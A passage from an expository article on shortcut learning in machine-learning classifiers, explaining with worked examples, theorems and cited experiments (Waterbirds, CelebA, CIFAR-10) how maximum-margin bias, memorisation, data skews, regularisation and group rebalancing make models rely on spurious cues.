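It could also use the cue and memorise the exceptions. A weight of 1/3 on the cue gives the 95 majority images a margin of 1 and the five minority images a margin of −1. Each minority image then needs another 2 from its incidental detail, which takes a weight of 2/10. The total squared weight is

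1/9 + 5 × (2/10)² ≈ 0.31

This is less than a third of the total for the intended feature. With 30 minority images, the same strategy would total 1/9 + 30 × (2/10)² ≈ 1.31, so the intended feature would have the smaller total.

The true maximum-margin solution blends these two pure strategies. One large weight adds more to the sum of squared weights than several small ones, so the solution with the smallest sum uses some of the intended feature, some of the cue and a little memorising of every image. With five minority images, that sum is only 0.21. The table shows how much each feature contributes to the margin of a majority image in the best blend. The last column gives the margin on a new mismatched image, whose incidental detail the classifier has never seen.

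| Minority images | Cost of cue plus memorising | Intended feature in best blend | Cue in best blend | Margin on a new mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.64 | −0.42 |
| 17 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.37 | +0.01 |
| 30 | 1.31 | 0.46 | 0.19 | +0.27 |
| 50 | 2.11 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |

With 16 or fewer minority images, the classifier gets every training image right and every new mismatched image wrong. The size of the cue also matters, because a larger cue needs a smaller weight.

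### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

A model is overparameterised if it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit every training example, so it can always memorise them. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that when each input contains far more numbers than there are examples, some weighted sum of those numbers can almost certainly separate the classes.

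In a 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues tested how this affects minority groups by training models of different sizes. They weighted minority pictures more heavily in the loss so that all four groups counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training picture exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, they kept an image network fixed and trained a classifier on random combinations of its outputs. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% with enough combinations to fit every training picture. Average error fell as the models grew.

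The small models could not memorise all the heavily weighted minority pictures, so they had to learn patterns that worked for every group. Without the extra weighting, small models also did badly on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues then varied the data in a simulation with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority. Given the noise levels they chose, the intended feature alone gives the right label about 84% of the time, so a model that used it would have to memorise about 480 examples, while one that used the cue would have to memorise only the 300 minority examples. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, a model that used the cue would have had to memorise 1,500 examples, and large models did better than small ones. Large models also stopped doing worse when the researchers replaced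 the cue with noise.

For linear classifiers, it has been proved that the squared weight grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the cue, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the intended feature. The intended feature needs more weight as the whole set grows because it is noisy and fails on a fixed share of all examples.

This explains why larger models can be worse, but Puli and colleagues point out that it does not solve the original puzzle. The intended feature in these examples does not predict the label perfectly, so even a statistically optimal classifier would use the cue. In the simulation, the cue was the better predictor.

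### Awkward examples in the majority

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, considered only tasks in which the intended feature always gives the right label. In the simplest, each example is two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the cue, which gives four kinds of example, like cows and camels on grass and sand. The maximum-margin solution ignores the cue here, however rare the exceptions are. It would also ignore the cue in the hundred images if their incidental details were removed, because there would be nothing left to memorise and any weight on the cue would make the exceptions harder to classify.

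Real images must therefore have some property that these examples lack. Nagarajan and colleagues found one by fitting maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits. The more digits they used, the larger the weights had to be. They suspect that larger samples contain more awkward examples. Among 95 animals on their usual ground, one may be half hidden behind a fence, which is less likely among the five on unusual ground. A classifier that uses only the body needs large weights to give the hidden animal a margin of 1. A classifier that also uses the ground can have smaller weights, because the ground helps it classify the 95 and it needs to use the body just strongly enough to classify the other five.

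Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. Let r be the length of the weights needed to classify the minority without the cue, divided by the length needed to classify everyone without it. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin solution lies between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1

When r is 0.04, for example, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. As r approaches 1, the upper limit falls to zero and the classifier ignores the cue.

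To test the idea, they trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an added cue that matched the label in anywhere from 50% to 100% of training examples. In the test examples, the cue was always wrong. Test accuracy fell steadily as the cue became more reliable in training, even though the classes could still be separated without it.

They argue that the same geometry explains some failures of deep networks. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line that correlated with the class lost at least 10 points of accuracy when the correlation changed. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test photographs had the green tint, even though colour carried no information about the label.

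### Stopping before the cue fades

Nagarajan and colleagues found a different cause, which is that gradient descent approaches its limit slowly. In the four-point example, that limit is the maximum-margin solution, which puts no weight on the cue, but a classifier trained for any realistic time still puts some weight on it.

The reason is easiest to see with the loss e^(−m), which closely matches the logistic loss at large margins. Suppose the intended feature contributes a to the score and the cue contributes b, so majority images have margin a + b and minority images a − b. With a minority of 5%, the pulls on the cue balance when

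0.95 · e^(−(a + b)) = 0.05 · e^(−(a − b))

which gives b = ½ log 19, or about 1.47. The cue's contribution stays there while a grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. Reducing the cue to a tenth of the intended feature takes a training time of more than five million. Reducing it to a twentieth takes about 14 trillion.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. Their theorem limits the cue's relative contribution to a multiple of log(p/(1 − p))/log t, where p is the majority's share of the data and t is training time. In the example above, the classifier gets all four kinds of image right once *a* exceeds 1.47, so its remaining reliance on the cue causes errors only if the cue is stronger or the intended feature is fainter in new images.

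Most datasets have both skews, so the researchers designed an experiment to separate them. They made two copies of each picture, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new awkward examples and leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but both a fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 relied more on the cue after the duplication. The frequency of majority examples in training therefore matters by itself. As in gradient starvation, confident answers leave too little gradient to correct the network.

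### Shortcuts without overparameterisation

Puli and colleagues trained a classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, so it was not overparameterised. But the cue failed on only about 100 of those examples, and the 298 noise numbers were more than enough for the classifier to memorise them. On new data, it was about 90% accurate where the cue matched the label and about 30% accurate where it didn't.

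A network can memorise an exception to the shortcut by adding that example's noise values to its weights. When it sees that example again, it multiplies each noise value by itself, and the products add up to about 298. For any other example, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 17, positive or negative. The benefit to the exception grows in proportion to d, the number of noise values, while the disturbance to other examples grows only with √d.

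Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the intended feature when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise dimensions for each exception, and the cue is large enough. Its accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance. The intended feature always predicts the label correctly, so the proof explains, for at least one kind of data, why a model can favour a less reliable cue.

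They blame the preference for maximum margins, which requires every margin to reach 1 but lets some become much larger than others. A classifier that uses only a perfect intended feature gives every example the same margin, and they proved that no other classifier does so in their set-up, which has fewer weights than examples. They therefore designed loss functions that favour equal margins. One follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin u, then gives a margin of m the same loss as a margin of 2u − m. If u is 2, for instance, a margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of 1. Pezeshki and colleagues' spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores, also encourages equal margins.

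The table shows worst-group accuracy for ordinary training and two of these losses. "Groups known" means the researchers used group labels on validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate. Each figure is the average of two runs.

| Loss | Waterbirds, groups known | Waterbirds, groups unknown | CelebA, groups known | CelebA, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
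| Logistic, reversed above u | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |

The new losses improved every score without changing the training pictures, though the Waterbirds score remained well below the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reached in 2019 by training on the worst group. The theory is also weaker for networks like these than for the linear classifier. In the hundred-image example, the best blend already gives every image a margin of 1, yet it relies mainly on the cue. Equal margins rule out shortcuts only if the model can't equalise the margins by memorising. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that overparameterised models have many solutions with equal margins, so the support for their deep network results comes from experiments rather than the theory.

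### A penalty on large weights

Small weights can also favour a cue when there is nothing to memorise. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli studied linear regression, which predicts a number and minimises the squared error. They added ridge regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights. To measure reliance on the background in a boat image, for instance, they combined that background with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and checked whether the output still followed the label "boat".

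With no penalty and more examples than weights, the regression on average learns no reliance on the cue, but a moderate penalty creates some. Suppose the label equals the intended feature, the cue has a correlation of 0.9 with that feature, and data is unlimited. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 on the intended feature and 0 on the cue. When λ is 0.1, they are 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting the weight between two similar features reduces the sum of squared weights. When λ is 10, both weights fall below 0.1. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, under certain conditions, the λ that performs best on an internal test lies in the range where reliance on the cue still rises with λ.

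An overparameterised two-layer network relied on the cue even without a penalty. A simpler network, whose first layer keeps its random weights, offers an explanation. It behaves like linear regression with a built-in penalty, which depends on the activation function and doesn't disappear however many units the network has. With tanh, the penalty was about 0.05 and the network relied on the cue. With an activation function much closer to a straight line, the penalty was about 0.005 and the reliance nearly vanished.

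Bombari and Mondelli's result seems to conflict with that of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that stronger penalties reduced worst-group error in large models. The results differ because Sagawa's models could memorise their training data and their loss counted minority pictures more heavily. The penalty discouraged memorising, so those pictures kept influencing which features the model used. Bombari and Mondelli's plain regression had too few weights to memorise its data, so the penalty mainly spread weight onto the cue.

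### Rebalancing the groups

Nagarajan and colleagues trace shortcuts to two skews in the data and prove that, in their simple tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the shortcut cue when both skews are absent. Puli and colleagues instead attribute shortcuts to the training method. Rebalancing helps test the first view because it evens out the groups in the data without changing how the model is trained.

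Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded pictures until every group was the same size as the smallest. This left 4.6% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained on the full dataset with extra weight on the minority. Their average errors were almost the same. With equal group sizes, larger models also did better on the worst group than smaller ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

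Giving minority pictures extra weight ought to achieve the same balance without wasting data. It doesn't if a large model trains for long enough. Counting a picture 19 times multiplies its loss by 19, and at large margins

19 · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 2.94))

The extra weight therefore has the same effect as a fixed 2.94 units of margin, which becomes negligible as margins grow. Copying the minority pictures doesn't help either. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) points out that sampling them more often is equivalent on average to weighting them. Every copy of a photograph also shows the same lens smudge, so a classifier only has to memorise it once.

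In the hundred-image example, discarding 90 majority images leaves five of each kind. The maximum-margin solution then gives the cue no weight, but the intended feature contributes only 0.09 to each margin and the rest comes from memorising. If 90 new mismatched images were collected instead, the solution would also give the cue no weight, and the intended feature would contribute 0.66. Puli and colleagues mention the same drawback of discarding data, which is that models overfit small datasets more easily.

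*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing groups, by cutting the larger to the size of the smaller, helps maximum-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. Without balancing, the larger group contains more of these examples. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' account of awkward examples in the majority.

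Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that discarding or reweighting data matched the best specialised methods. Reweighting's success is compatible with the theory if training stops, or a penalty takes effect, before the network memorises the minority. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than during training. In results collected in *SAGE* (2026), for example, the method from *Just Train Twice* reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA with group labels for validation, but 40.6% without them.

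A program can sometimes find the minority pictures without labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged likely ones in Waterbirds by measuring how sensitive a trained network was to small changes. In a single run on this one dataset, rebalancing with those flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, although the method flagged about twice as many pictures as it should have.

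There is also evidence against balancing. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. A run counted as successful if the model answered every question correctly on a test where the cue always gave the wrong answer.

| Cue matches label in training | Successful runs, one layer | Successful runs, two layers |
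|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer model in the table had one attention head, which lets a transformer combine information from different positions, and the two-layer model had two in each layer. Chou and Hoang suggest that once the larger model had learned the cue, the exceptions dominated its gradient and pushed it towards the correct rule, though their evidence for this is correlational. At 50%, the cue carried no information, so when the larger model failed there, it had failed to learn a difficult rule rather than taken a shortcut. The experiment is better evidence that an uneven dataset can help a model learn such a rule than that balancing makes models rely on cues.

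The evidence suggests that both the data and the learner contribute to shortcut learning. Sagawa and colleagues reduced errors by changing only the data, and Puli and colleagues did so by changing only the loss. Both results fit a mechanism that requires rare counterexamples and a learner biased towards solutions with small weights over those that use only the intended feature.

### From linear models to deep networks

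The proofs about small weights apply most directly to the last layer of an image network, which computes a weighted sum. When the earlier layers are fixed, as in Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, training only fits a linear model with many inputs. The theory also fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks detected the bird but gave the background more weight.

It is less clear what happens when all the layers are trained together. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to networks where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Many ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Once the loss is low enough, the margin relative to the size of the weights tends to increase during training. But training approaches a solution that meets necessary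 conditions for the largest margin, and solutions with smaller margins can meet them too. The earlier layers can also enlarge or shrink a feature, so the sizes of the cue and the intended feature in the original image don't determine which one the network can use with smaller weights.

Memorising can't be the only cause of shortcuts. The network that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied relied on a nearly perfect cue even though it had nothing to memorise. In Waterbirds, the network relied on the background most before it had fitted every training picture. Memorising better explains why a network doesn't unlearn a shortcut later, and it may be why Qiu and colleagues' networks did worse when trained on limited datasets than on unlimited new examples.

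The account is plausible for photographs of cows, because pictures of cows away from grass are rare and every photograph contains incidental detail. It fits the pneumonia X-rays less well. Only about a third of Mount Sinai's images had pneumonia, so a classifier that could identify only the hospital would still predict "no pneumonia" for every patient, and would have as many positive images to memorise as a classifier that had no information. At the other extreme, the COVID-19 datasets that combined two separate collections had no exceptions to memorise.
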